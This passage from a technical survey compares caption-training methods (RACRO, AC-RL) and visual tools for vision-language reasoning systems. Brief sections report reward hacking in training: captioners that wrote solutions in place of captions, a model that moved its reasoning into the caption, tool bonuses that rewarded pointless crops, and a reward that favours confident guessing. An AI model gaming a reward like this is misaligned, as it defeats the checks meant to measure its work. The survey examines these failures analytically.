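The cost comparison by Zhang and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to an equal-budget test, and it ends in a near tie. The tests in IdealGPT, ProReason and Be My Eyes that varied the number of turns all let longer exchanges use more computation. None gave the one-turn version the same budget, which it could have used for, say, a longer description or several attempts followed by a vote.

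Such a test's result would also depend on how much the single message can hold. In the text-based question-answering setup of *Latent-Lens* (2026), the VLM replies in a word or short phrase and a small text model receives that reply once, so almost any follow-up would add information. In Be My Eyes, the captioner knows the question and can write up to 2,048 tokens in a turn, which leaves far less for the reasoner to ask about.

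## Can a captioner learn to supply what the reasoner would have asked for?

When a reasoner requests the position of the right-hand needle, the request shows that the first caption left it out. Researchers can use such requests to train the captioner, by rewarding captions that make them unnecessary. Once the captioner reliably writes such captions, the system can go back to a single pass. Be My Eyes gives some reason to expect this to work, since its first description supplied more than 90% of the total gain on three of four benchmarks.

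### RACRO: rewarding a caption for the reasoner's answer

The basic form of this training involves no questions. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning via Reward-Optimized Captioning*, trained captioners with a method called RACRO, which repeats four steps:

1. The captioner, a Qwen2.5-VL model, receives an image and a question and writes four captions.
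2. A text-only reasoner with 7 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, tries to answer the question from each caption.
3. A program compares each answer with the known one. The caption earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes captions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reasoner doesn't change.

In step 4, the weight of caption i is (Rᵢ − R̄)/σ, where Rᵢ is its reward, R̄ is the average of the four rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The training questions came from ViRL39K, the mostly mathematical set that Tu and colleagues also used.

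When the finished system answers a question, the reasoner receives both the caption and a tentative solution, which the VLM writes by trying to answer the question itself. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks of visual mathematics, science and logic, all with the same 7-billion-parameter reasoner.

| What produces the answer | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone, with the image | 34.6% | 42.0% |
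| Reasoner with the question only | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Reasoner with an untrained caption | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Reasoner with a tentative solution | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Reasoner with both | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| Reasoner with both, after caption training | 41.6% | 46.9% |

Caption training added 3.2 points for the smaller VLM and 1.6 for the larger one. About 40% of the smaller VLM's gain came from a nine-point rise on a version of MathVerse that puts the problem text inside the picture. There is no result for trained captions without the tentative solution, so it isn't clear how well they would work alone. Untrained captions did worse than the VLM working by itself.

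Gou and colleagues left the tentative solution out during training because the reasoner could use it without using the caption, and the caption would then be rewarded without contributing to the answer. When they included the solution, the final scores were 40.8% and 45.8%.

This reward doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure. A caption that mentions only a grey pipe earns 0, and so does one that gives the left gauge's reading but omits the right one, unless the reasoner happens to guess correctly. If each caption has a 5% chance of being sufficient, all four will fail 81% of the time. Every reward then equals the average, and the captioner learns nothing from that question.

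### AC-RL: a smaller reward for answers that needed a question

*Clarification as Supervision* (Gkountouras and Titov, 2025) introduces adaptive-clarification reinforcement learning (AC-RL), which lets the reasoner ask one question during training. A caption that leaves out a needed detail can then still earn a partial reward.

The captioner is the only model that trains. The reasoner, a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed. A frozen VLM, typically a copy of the captioner from before training, answers the clarification requests. The reward depends on how the reasoner reached its answer:

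- 1 for a right answer without a clarification request
- 0.7 for a right answer after a clarification request
- 0 for a wrong answer

Only the first caption affects the training update, because in the finished system the captioner writes one caption and the reasoner has to answer from it. If the captioner also trained on its replies to requests, it could raise its reward by improving those replies rather than the first caption.

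In a training episode based on the gauge example, the captioner receives the photograph and the question of which gauge reads higher, and by how much. It writes that two gauges with dials from 0 to 10 bar stand on a grey pipe, and that the left one reads 6.2 bar. The reasoner is prompted to request crucial missing details rather than guess, so it requests the reading on the right gauge. The frozen VLM replies with 4.8 bar. The reasoner answers that the left gauge is higher by 1.4 bar, which matches the known answer, and the caption receives a reward of 0.7.

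The effect of that 0.7 reward depends on the other seven captions for the same question. Suppose one of the eight gives both readings correctly, three give only the left reading, and four misread a needle. The average reward is about 0.39, so training reinforces the three incomplete captions along with the complete one. Under a right-or-wrong reward with no questions allowed, the average would be 0.125, and training would discourage the incomplete captions as strongly as the misreadings. Later in training, perhaps four of the eight captions are complete and four are incomplete. The average is then 0.85, so training discourages the incomplete captions, which still receive 0.7.

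The captioner receives only a score for the whole caption, not the text of the request, so it has to discover by trial which details raise the score. A score of 0.7 also doesn't always mean that the caption is nearly complete. If the caption mentions only the pipe and two white dials, the reasoner can ask for both readings in one request, and the caption still scores 0.7.

In effect, AC-RL trains the captioner to maximize

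J = P(right without asking) + 0.7 × P(right after asking).

Gkountouras and Titov prove that the basic gradient estimate for J is unbiased, because the randomness of the two frozen models doesn't depend on the captioner's parameters, though the clipping and rescaling in their full algorithm introduce some bias. But J differs from single-pass accuracy. A caption that leads the reasoner to answer directly, with a 60% chance of being right, scores 0.60, while one that leads it to ask first, with a 90% chance of being right afterwards, scores 0.63. Training rewards the second caption more, even though nobody will answer the reasoner's question when the system is in use.

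### What AC-RL adds to the scores

Gkountouras and Titov also trained on ViRL39K and tested on the same seven benchmarks. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results on four of these and its average over all seven. The reasoner could not ask questions in any of these tests.

| System | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | DynaMath | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 64.5% | 21.9% | 28.8% | 13.4% | 34.6% |
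| Untrained captioner and reasoner | 59.7% | 32.8% | 29.2% | 14.2% | 39.0% |
| Captioner trained with right-or-wrong reward | 62.6% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 17.6% | 40.3% |
| Captioner trained with AC-RL | 63.8% | 36.8% | 34.4% | 24.8% | 43.4% |

Adding the reasoner raised the average by 4.4 points, and AC-RL raised it by another 4.4. Used in place of AC-RL, the right-or-wrong reward added only 1.3 points. With InternVL3-2B as the captioner, AC-RL raised the average from 39.3% to 42.6%, but there is no result for the right-or-wrong reward with that captioner.

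More than half of AC-RL's advantage over the right-or-wrong reward came from two benchmarks, DynaMath and LogicVista. DynaMath counts a question as right only if the system solves every variant of it, so the 7.2-point gain is about 36 of its 501 questions. On MathVista, the system with AC-RL still scored slightly below the VLM working alone.

The right-or-wrong version resembles RACRO but differs from the published system. With the same VLM and a 32-billion-parameter reasoner of the same kind, RACRO averaged 47.5% on these benchmarks, but its reasoner also received the tentative solution. AC-RL therefore hasn't been shown to beat the full RACRO system, nor has RACRO been shown to beat AC-RL, because their inputs differed.

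Some direct evidence suggests that partial rewards help in the way Gkountouras and Titov intended. Near the end of training, all eight captions earned the same reward in about 42% of cases under the right-or-wrong reward and 31% under AC-RL, so AC-RL more often had differences in reward to learn from. However, Gkountouras and Titov tried only one value for the partial reward. Giving the full reward for a right answer even after a question would show whether the penalty for asking matters, or only the extra chance to succeed.

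### Does the reasoner have less left to ask?

To find out whether the captions had become more complete, Gkountouras and Titov ran further tests in which the reasoner could ask one question.

| Benchmark and captioner training | Share of questions with a request | Accuracy in one pass | Accuracy with one request allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision, right-or-wrong reward | 40.69% | 34.31% | 37.20% | +2.89 points |
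| MathVision, AC-RL | 28.95% | 36.71% | 37.66% | +0.95 |
| MathVerse, right-or-wrong reward | 49.57% | 31.09% | 35.15% | +4.06 |
| MathVerse, AC-RL | 30.28% | 36.80% | 34.26% | −2.54 |

After AC-RL, the reasoner asked less often and gained less from asking. When it was allowed a request, accuracy with the two captioners differed by only 0.5 points on MathVision and 0.9 points on MathVerse, where the AC-RL captioner was behind. So AC-RL seems mainly to move information from the reply into the first caption. A developer willing to let the reasoner ask at inference time could apparently get similar accuracy from the simpler reward.

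The AC-RL rows may not describe the same captioner as the others. Their one-pass scores of 36.71% and 36.80% match InternVL3-2B's scores in the main results, while the right-or-wrong rows match Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores of 36.84% and 34.39%. If only the one-pass scores are misplaced, the changes for AC-RL become +0.82 and −0.13 points, and the apparent harm from asking on MathVerse nearly disappears. If both AC-RL rows come from InternVL, the table compares two different VLMs, and the fall in requests might have little to do with the reward. The reported change of −2.54 points is therefore not reliable evidence that extra details introduced noise.

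Fewer requests also don't prove that the captions contain more correct details. Suppose a needle is hard to read, and both the captioner and its frozen copy have a 50% chance of reading it correctly. The captioner's expected reward is 0.5 if it states a reading, but 0.35 if it admits that it can't read the needle and the reasoner asks. The penalty favours a confident guess over admitting doubt. Accuracy also rose, so guessing can't explain the whole change, but the analysis counts requests and right answers without checking the captions against the images.

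The gains over an untrained captioner were largest in subjects where leaving a number out of the caption would matter. AC-RL added 10.4 points on angle questions and 8.3 on transformation geometry in MathVision, and 18.7 on solid geometry in DynaMath. This fits the idea that the captioner learned to report measurements and positions, though these categories may also differ in how much reasoning they require.

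### What the "denied clarification" figures measure

Gkountouras and Titov also argue that AC-RL makes the remaining requests more important. They take the questions on which the reasoner made a request and look up its accuracy on them in the one-pass test. The drop from denying a request should be the accuracy on these questions with clarification minus the accuracy without it. On MathVision, they report drops of 14.21 points for AC-RL and 11.43 for the right-or-wrong reward. On MathVerse, they report drops of 3.47 and 2.66 points, respectively.

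For AC-RL on MathVision, 14.21 is the overall one-pass accuracy of 36.71% minus the accuracy of 22.50% on questions with requests. The other three figures are calculated the same way. All four figures show that the reasoner makes requests on harder-than-average questions, but they don't measure how much it gains from the replies.

The other published figures allow a rough estimate of that gain. MathVision has 3,040 questions, so the 2.89 points that clarification added for the right-or-wrong captioner equal about 88 more correct answers. The reasoner made 1,237 requests. If its answers to the other questions stayed the same, clarification raised accuracy on the questions with requests by about 7 points, from 22.9% to 30.0%. For AC-RL, clarification added 0.95 points overall, or about 29 correct answers over 880 requests, which is a gain of about 3.3 points on the questions with requests.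 By this estimate, the remaining requests were less useful after AC-RL, which is the opposite of what Gkountouras and Titov conclude.

The figure for AC-RL is weaker evidence, because the captioners may have been mixed up and because 29 answers is a small difference. That difference would be within two standard deviations of zero if 210 or more answers changed between the two runs. A similar estimate isn't possible for MathVerse, because the request counts and rates imply about 1,000 questions for one captioner and 910 for the other, although both should have been tested on the same questions.

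### When the captioner solves the problem instead

A captioner rewarded when the reasoner answers correctly can also raise its reward by writing a solution. In RACRO's experiments, a tentative solution from the 3-billion-parameter VLM helped the reasoner more than a caption from an untrained captioner did. AC-RL's prompt tells the captioner not to answer the question, but the reward does not enforce this.

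In a later version of their work, which renames the system RAPID, Gou and colleagues added a penalty for outputs that contain no real caption. The penalty raised the average from 52.1% to 53.2% with a 7-billion-parameter captioner. They inspected 400 outputs of the trained captioner by hand. Nineteen were solutions or otherwise invalid as captions, and the automatic check had caught 14 of them.

The same problem arises when a single VLM writes a caption and then reasons from it. *Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM to write a caption, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The VLM earns an extra reward of 0.1 if its own language model can answer the question from the caption alone. One training run produced a model that put a short chain of reasoning in the caption and left the reasoning section empty. The prompt for the caption check therefore includes an instruction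 to reject captions that contain explanations or answers.

In smaller experiments that each trained on a single dataset, instructing the model to write a caption first raised scores by 2.7 to 6.2 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The caption reward, which checks that the caption is sufficient, added another 1.8 to 2.5 points, so most of the gain evidently came from writing the caption.

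Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use a similar check but calculate the updates for the caption and the answer separately. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.7% for a model trained on the same 47,000 examples with a reward for the answer only. They also measured how often a model answered correctly even though a separate judge model could not reach the right answer from its description. This rate should fall if rewarding the description makes answers depend more on it. The published average for the 7-billion-parameter model falls from 10.1% to 9.8%, but the seven rates listed beside it average 8.7% with or without that reward. The results for this model therefore don't clearly show that its answers depend more on its descriptions, even though its scores improved.

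### What a single pass gives up

A trained captioner saves an exchange each time the reasoner would have asked, but may make every caption longer. Suppose it adds d tokens to each caption, while a system that can ask spends m tokens on each exchange and needs one for a share q of its questions. Writing more at first uses fewer tokens if

d < qm.

On MathVision, the captioner trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a request rate of roughly 0.41. At q = 0.41 and 300 tokens per exchange, the extra description must stay below 123 tokens for a single pass to use fewer tokens. Gkountouras and Titov limit captions to 800 tokens but don't report how long they became, so we can't tell which system used fewer. A single pass is also simpler to run and avoids the wait for a second reply. However, training the 3-billion-parameter captioner took about 50 hours on eight GPUs, plus separate hardware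 for the reasoner.

Caption length can depend heavily on which reasoner supplies the rewards. In the RAPID experiments, captions averaged 654 tokens with the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation and 153 with Qwen3-8B, a stronger reasoner. A stronger reasoner may need less information, which would reduce the captioner's incentive to include it. Gou and colleagues tried to test whether length itself improves accuracy by lengthening the short captions to about 627 tokens. They describe a minor improvement, but their table shows identical scores for the short and lengthened captions on all seven benchmarks, and the same seven scores for a captioner trained with a different penalty. This can hardly be coincidence, so the effect of length remains unclear.

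A captioner trained for one reasoner might also work badly with another. RACRO provides some evidence against this. Its captioners trained with only the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, yet they also improved results with smaller and larger R1 distillations and with QwQ-32B, another text-only reasoner. The gains were larger with stronger reasoners. AC-RL has been tested with only one reasoner, and it also depends on how often that reasoner requests details, because a request changes the reward. If the reasoner almost never makes a request, AC-RL becomes training with a right-or-wrong reward. If it always makes one, no caption can earn more than 0.7, and the reward no longer favors complete captions.

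Details are hardest to supply in advance when they become relevant only partway through the reasoning, as in the earlier example of the pipe with ten junctions. AC-RL allows only one request per question, so a caption that omits details needed at several such steps will usually receive no reward, just as it would under the right-or-wrong reward.

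## What changes when the reasoner calls crops, detectors and text readers?

When a reasoner asks a captioner about the right-hand gauge a second time, the same model processes the same pixels, so a needle that was too small to read is no larger. A *visual tool*, which is a program that acts on the image, can supply something the captioner didn't have. Examples include a crop that enlarges one region, a detector that finds objects, and a text reader (OCR) that copies out printed words and numbers.

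### What a tool call contains

A model calls a tool by writing a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and its arguments. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, publish the full definition of a typical cropping tool. It takes three arguments:

- the corners of a box, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image
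- a label for the object in the box
- the number of the image, counting from 0

The model receives this definition with its instructions. When it writes a call, a separate program converts the coordinates to pixels, cuts out the region and adds the result, called the *observation*, to the conversation. If the program can't interpret the call, it returns an error message instead. The model then continues with the whole exchange in its input, and either makes another call or answers.

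Suppose the photograph of the gauges is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and each dial is about 200 pixels across. A box from (620, 400) to (670, 467) would cover pixels 2,480 to 2,680 from left to right, just enough for the right-hand dial. Models often shrink large pictures before they process them. *InSight-o3* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit for OpenAI's models as roughly 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. In a photograph shrunk to that width, the dial is 64 pixels across. If its scale runs three-quarters of the way round, marks 0.2 bar apart are about 3 pixels apart on the rim, compared with about 9 pixels in a crop from the original file.

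### What a text-only reasoner can do with the result

A crop comes back as an image, which only a reasoner that accepts images can use. Other tools return text. For the two gauges, the difference looks like this:

| Tool | Observation | What a text-only reasoner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Two labels with box coordinates | There are two gauges, and which is on the left |
| Text reader | "0", "2", "4" and so on, and "bar" | The range and unit of each dial |
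| Needle-measuring program | Two angles | Both readings, after some arithmetic |
| Crop | An enlarged picture of one dial | Nothing, until a VLM describes the picture |

The detector and the text reader don't give the readings, because a needle is not text, though digital displays would be easy. A program that measured the needles' angles would be enough. On a dial whose scale covers 270° for 10 bar, a needle θ degrees from the zero mark reads 10θ/270 bar, so angles of 167.4° and 129.6° give 6.2 and 4.8 bar. But someone has to build that program first, and general toolsets rarely include one.

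A reasoner that can see requests the two crops and reads the dials itself. A text-only reasoner needs a captioner to describe each crop, as in SeeingEye's cropping tool, so the reading still depends on the captioner, although the captioner now sees a larger dial.

In *VipAct*, Zhang, Rossi and colleagues measured how much a controller's performance drops when it can't see images. Their controller, GPT-4o, plans the work and calls two kinds of helper: VLMs with special prompts, which describe or compare images, and specialist vision programs. The programs return text, pictures or both. For example, the object detector returns a list of boxes and a copy of the image with the boxes drawn on it, while the depth estimator returns only a grey-scale picture of distances.

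In one test, the researchers gave the controller file names instead of the images. It could still send the files to its helpers, so it was in effect a text reasoner with an interactive bridge. Its average over ten tasks from Blink, a benchmark of quick visual judgements, fell from 73.6% to 64.4%. GPT-4o with the images and no helpers scored 63.7%, so the helpers roughly made up for the controller not seeing the images on this benchmark. They did not make up for it on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that a common image encoder confuses. The controller scored 54.0% on MMVP without the images and 70.7% with them, while GPT-4o alone scored 68.0%.

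The largest drop on Blink was in judging which of two points is closer, where the score fell from 90.8% to 69.4%. This is consistent with the depth tool returning only a picture. Removing all the specialist programs but letting the controller keep its images lowered the score on that task slightly less, to 72.6%.

### Writing a program in advance or choosing one call at a time

Text-only controllers go back to 2023. In VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model read the question and wrote a complete program of calls to vision tools before any of it ran. MM-REACT followed ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, makes a call and reads the result before it chooses the next call.

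A program for the gauges might find every gauge, sort them from left to right, read the first two and subtract. If the detector returns three boxes because a window reflects one of the dials, the program still reads the first two, and one of them may be the reflection. If the detector returns no boxes, the program stops with an error. Its writer could add a branch for either case, but would have to anticipate it, because the whole program is written before it runs. A controller that chooses each call after the previous observation can look more closely at the third box, or search for "dial" when "gauge" finds nothing.

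In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a controller of this second kind to locate objects for a training set. It sends a short noun phrase to SAM3, a model that outlines the matching objects in an image. The controller can then check the outlines on the full image and in close-up, reject the wrong ones, reword the phrase if the search missed its target, or report that it found nothing. It isn't allowed to write its own coordinates, so every location in the data comes from a SAM3 outline.

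That controller has the image, so it can recover from detection errors much more easily. A text-only reasoner can react when a detector returns an empty list, or three gauges when the question mentions two. But it can't tell that a box labelled "gauge" is around a clock unless it asks a captioner to check.

Choosing calls one at a time also doesn't help when no available call returns the missing fact. The VipAct experiments tested all three of the 2023 systems with GPT-4o as the language model. On the depth task, where red circles mark the points to compare, all three scored below 1%. Their tools could not find the circles, and the generated code often failed to run. On counting, MM-REACT scored 30.0%, ViperGPT 29.2% and VisProg 3.3%, while GPT-4o answering directly from the image scored 50.8%. These results show that a controller can do little without suitable tools, but they are a poor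 guide to how the systems perform on the kind of task they were built for. The systems were not designed for pictures with added markings, and the scores come from the developers of a competing system.

### Training a model to crop and zoom

In most recent work, the reasoner is itself a VLM, trained by reinforcement learning to decide when and where to crop. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trains it without a cold start. After each stretch of reasoning, the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a region to crop. The crop is added to the conversation and the model continues, with at most six crops per question. Training updates the model only on the text it wrote, not on the crops.

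The reward for each attempt is

R = R(answer) + R(format) + R(tool),

where the last term is a bonus that an attempt earns only if it used at least one crop and its answer was right.

The bonus is needed because models in training tend to stop cropping. At first they choose poor regions, so attempts with a crop do worse than attempts without one. Suppose 40% of attempts with a crop are right, compared with 60% of those without. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes cropping rarer before the model learns to do it well. If correct answers that used a crop get a bonus of b, the average reward for an attempt with a crop is 0.4(1 + b), leaving format aside. This exceeds the 0.6 average for attempts without a crop when b is above 0.5. A bonus given for every crop would only need to exceed 0.2, but it would also reward pointless crops followed by wrong answers.

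Zheng and colleagues tried all three arrangements. Without the bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. With an unconditional bonus, it kept cropping, but only minimally, and scored 87.4% on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs. With the conditional bonus, it scored 90.1%. In that case it cropped more and more often for the first 45 rounds of training, inaccurately at first, and then cropped less often and more accurately.

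Even a bonus given only for correct answers can reward crops that don't help. If the model has the same chance p of answering correctly with or without a crop, adding one raises its expected reward by bp, where b is the size of the bonus.

*Pixel Reasoner*, another 7-billion-parameter model from 2025, had the same difficulty. The paper calls it a "learning trap" because the model is already better at reasoning in text, so it neglects visual operations and never becomes skilled at them. The remedy combines supervised examples at the start with a curiosity bonus for continuing to try the operations. Use of these operations still fell over the first 50 training updates, then stayed level for about 150 more. The model began to benefit from them only after about 200 updates.

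A third approach changes the training questions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, used SAM3 to find small objects in large images and a VLM to write questions about them, so they knew the correct crop for each question. During training they had the current model answer each question from the whole image, and again with the correct crop supplied. They kept the question only if

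accuracy with the crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ,

where δ is a chosen margin. A question drops out once the model no longer needs the crop. Zhao and colleagues could then afford to give a bonus for correct answers *without* a crop, on questions that the model already answers reliably. With that bonus but no selection of questions, cropping fell below 1% of attempts by step 24 of 40. With both, it was still at 88.8% at the end.

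### Giving the search to a second model

Separate models can do the reasoning and the cropping. In InSight-o3, a reasoner such as GPT-5-mini describes the region to find in ordinary words, for instance the chart of a company's revenue over the last decade. A searcher, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finds the region and returns it.

Li and colleagues trained only the searcher, on two kinds of task. In the first, the descriptions were prepared in advance and the correct box was known. The reward depended on the overlap between the searcher's box and the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, with no reward below a threshold. In the second, the requests came from the reasoner during training and had no correct box, so the searcher earned its main reward only if the reasoner rated the region helpful and then answered correctly. In both tasks, the searcher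 also had to crop at least once to check its choice.

GPT-5-mini averaged 53.7% over six benchmarks alone and 64.9% with the searcher. On O3-Bench, a set of 345 questions about dense charts and maps that the same researchers wrote, its score rose from 39.0% to 61.5%. With an untrained searcher, it scored 47.5%. The researchers had removed every question that GPT-5-mini and two other models could all answer without help, which leaves a searcher more room to improve the score than an unfiltered set would.

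A poor searcher can make results worse. GPT-4o's score on the hard part of VisualProbe, another test of fine detail, fell from 26.4% to 15.4% with the untrained searcher and recovered only to 25.5% with the trained one.

Some of the searcher's benefit comes from higher resolution. When Li and colleagues limited Gemini-2.5-Flash to images of about 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, adding a searcher raised its average score from 53.3% to 60.7%. When they raised the limit to 3,500 by 3,500, the model scored 61.7% without a searcher and 64.7% with one. Raising the limit alone helped slightly more than adding the searcher alone, and it reduced the searcher's gain from 7.4 points to 3.0.

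InSight-o3's reasoner sees both the original image and the regions its searcher returns. None of these experiments paired such a searcher with a text-only reasoner, which would need a captioner to describe the regions in text.

### How much of the improvement comes from the tool?

DeepEyes scored 18.9 points higher on V* than the model it started from. That gain combines the effect of the crops with the effect of training on thousands of questions about small details. Zheng and colleagues also trained the same model on the same questions with text-only reasoning, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

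| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, text only | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with crops | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

On V*, which has 191 questions, the crops added three correct answers. On HR-Bench 4K they made almost no difference. They mattered only on HR-Bench 8K, which has the largest images, and text-only training made the model worse there. Zheng and colleagues describe cropping as superior on all the benchmarks, but their 4K scores don't support that.

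Comparing scores between papers does not reliably show the effect of cropping. Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training scores 71.2% on V* according to Zheng and colleagues, 75.5% in *InSight-o3*, 78.0% according to Ma and colleagues and 78.5% in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. This seven-point spread, presumably from differences in prompts and image sizes, is larger than most of the effects of cropping.

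Ma and colleagues ran the most careful test. They trained two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only correct answers. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with the cropping tool. Every 80 training updates, they tested each model on six benchmarks, once with the tool and once without it.

| Model and test | Before training | After training |
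|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tool | 48.36% | 63.36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tool available | 41.93% | 65.35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no tool | 52.99% | 69.31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tool available | 61.24% | 74.23% |

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 23.4 points with the tool and by 15 points without it. Another 6.4 points of the gain with the tool only made up for the untrained model doing worse with the tool than without it. The remaining 2 points are the trained model's advantage with the tool, and the 95% intervals for the two final scores overlap (60.6% to 65.9% without it, 62.8% to 68.0% with it). Qwen3-VL benefited more from the tool, but the advantage shrank from about 8 points to 5 during training because the model improved faster without it.

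Ma and colleagues attribute 30% of the total change during training to the tool for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Those shares count changes in either direction. For Qwen3-VL, the 22% is mostly a decrease in the tool's lead, so it doesn't measure the tool's contribution to the gain.

Calling a tool can make a right answer wrong as well as correct a wrong one, just as extra turns of conversation can. Ma and colleagues measured how both effects changed during training. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool, the share of right answers made wrong fell from 39.8% to 4.4%, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%. For Qwen3-VL, the first share fell from 15.7% to 6.8% and the second from 41.1% to 36.6%. The questions a model still gets wrong without the tool are harder as training goes on, which holds down the correction rate. But the rate also hardly improved on questions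 that a model got wrong without the tool both before and after training.

The split also captures the tool's effects on questions where the model never called it. Before training, showing Qwen3-VL the tool's definition while forbidding its use lowered average accuracy from 53.0% to 40.0%. A fair test without the tool therefore has to remove the definition too, as this one did. The researchers also trained both VLMs without the tool. When tested without tools, these versions scored within one percentage point of the tool-trained ones, so practice with cropping had not made the models noticeably better at seeing the whole image.

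These results depend on the training questions. Zhao and colleagues, who selected questions on which a crop helps, found a clearer benefit:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | HR-Bench 8K | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.5% | 67.9% | 42.5% |
| Trained and tested without crops | 86.9% | 70.6% | 51.0% |
| Trained and tested with crops | 90.1% | 77.3% | 56.8% |

Crops account for 3.2 of the 11.6 points gained on V*, but 6.7 of the 9.4 gained on HR-Bench 8K. Removing the crop tool from the trained model at test time lowered its HR-Bench 8K score to 71.5%, which agrees well with the result of the separate training run.

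Earlier models gained much less. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and a third model, CodeV, with and without cropping. All three cropped on more than 94% of questions, and cropping raised their scores by 3 points at most. It lowered DeepEyes's score on V* and Pixel Reasoner's on HR-Bench 8K. Whether a crop's contents affect such models' answers is a question about hallucination, covered in the next section. These are all small open models, and the benefit may differ for a frontier model that picks up more of the image before cropping.

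### What tools repair and what they leave

Crops help most when detail is lost to low resolution, as with small text and small objects in very large images. Rotated text is also easy to correct. When Zheng and colleagues gave DeepEyes an image-rotation tool without further training, its score on randomly rotated text rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

Detectors are well suited to counting and locating objects because they return counts and positions as numbers, which a text-only reasoner can use. In VipAct, GPT-4o's counting score rose from 50.8% to 70.0% with the full set of helpers, but was only 57.4% with every helper except the specialist programs. Marking each object with a point may work better for counting than drawing a box around it. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, a model trained to use points counted better than one trained to use boxes, although the two did about equally well on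 spatial questions.

Tools don't help a model that fails to call them or crops the wrong region. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without a cropping tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with the tool available. In 271 of these cases, the trained model didn't call the tool. The researchers inspected 100 of the 271 and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 cases where the model did crop, it chose the wrong region 52 times. In 37 others, the crop contained the answer but the model still got it wrong, and in the remaining 10 the detail was too small or unclear even when enlarged. If the inspected sample is typical, missed calls make up about 60% of the 370 failures, and better cropping tools would not fix them.

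A text-only reasoner probably has more trouble choosing a region to crop, since it has only a caption to go on. If the caption doesn't mention the gauges, the reasoner has no information about where to crop. A detector can help by listing objects with their positions, if the reasoner asks for the right kind of object.

Some questions depend on evidence that isn't in any single region of the image. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) argues that a crop can include irrelevant surroundings yet miss what the question needs, such as the overall layout, the dominant colour or a relation between distant parts. The paper uses this argument to motivate its own method, which passes visual information to the model as lists of numbers instead of crops. VipAct's results also suggest that such questions are difficult. Its helpers raised GPT-4o's score by only 2.5 points on questions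 that compare two views of a scene, and by 3.8 on matching object parts that have the same function. In a sample of VipAct's errors, 14% came from misjudging how objects lie relative to one another and 13% from misjudging which way an object faces.

Diagrams are similar. DeepEyes gained 18.9 points on V*, but only 1.0 to 1.9 on the visual math benchmarks MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision. The lines in a geometry problem are usually large enough to see. The hard part is working out which lines are parallel or which angle a label belongs to, and enlarging part of the figure doesn't settle that.

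In the earlier example of a pipe with ten junctions, a detector could list every valve and its coordinates, and a text reader could copy every label. Neither would show which pipe leads to which valve. A crop around one junction would show whether its valve is open but would cut off the pipes at the edges, so the reasoner would have to follow them from crop to crop. A text-only reasoner would have to do this from descriptions of the crops, and a mistake at any junction would lead it to the wrong gauge.

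## Do requested details reduce hallucination?

A *hallucination* here means a visual detail that any model states but the image does not support. The term covers both a captioner's misreading and a detail that the reasoner makes up.

Answer accuracy does not measure hallucination, so a system can answer more questions correctly while inventing as many details as before. Suppose the captioner reads both pressure gauges a full bar too high, at 7.2 and 5.8 bar. The difference is still 1.4 bar, so the reasoner gives the right answer from two false readings. If the captioner instead reports 6.2 and 4.8 bar correctly, but the reasoner subtracts badly and writes 1.6, the answer is wrong even though both readings are accurate.

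### Four routes to error

| What goes wrong | Example with the gauges | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoner fills a gap without asking | The caption gives no readings, and the reasoner assumes 5 and 7 bar | Can remove the error |
| The captioner accepts a false assumption in a request | The reasoner asks where the red zone on the right dial starts. There is no red zone, but the captioner replies "at 8 bar" | Can create the error |
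| The reasoner trusts a wrong observation | The captioner misreads the right needle as 8.4 bar | Can remove or create the error |
| The reasoner ignores a correct observation | The captioner reports 4.8 bar, but the reasoner keeps the 7 bar it assumed earlier | Does not remove the error |

Asking helps most when the caption has a gap, provided that the reasoner notices it. False assumptions are a risk that comes with asking. A text-only reasoner has to guess what else is in the picture from the caption and from what it knows about gauges in general, so some of its requests will concern things that aren't there. (A user's question can contain a false assumption too, and then a fixed-caption bridge has the same problem.)

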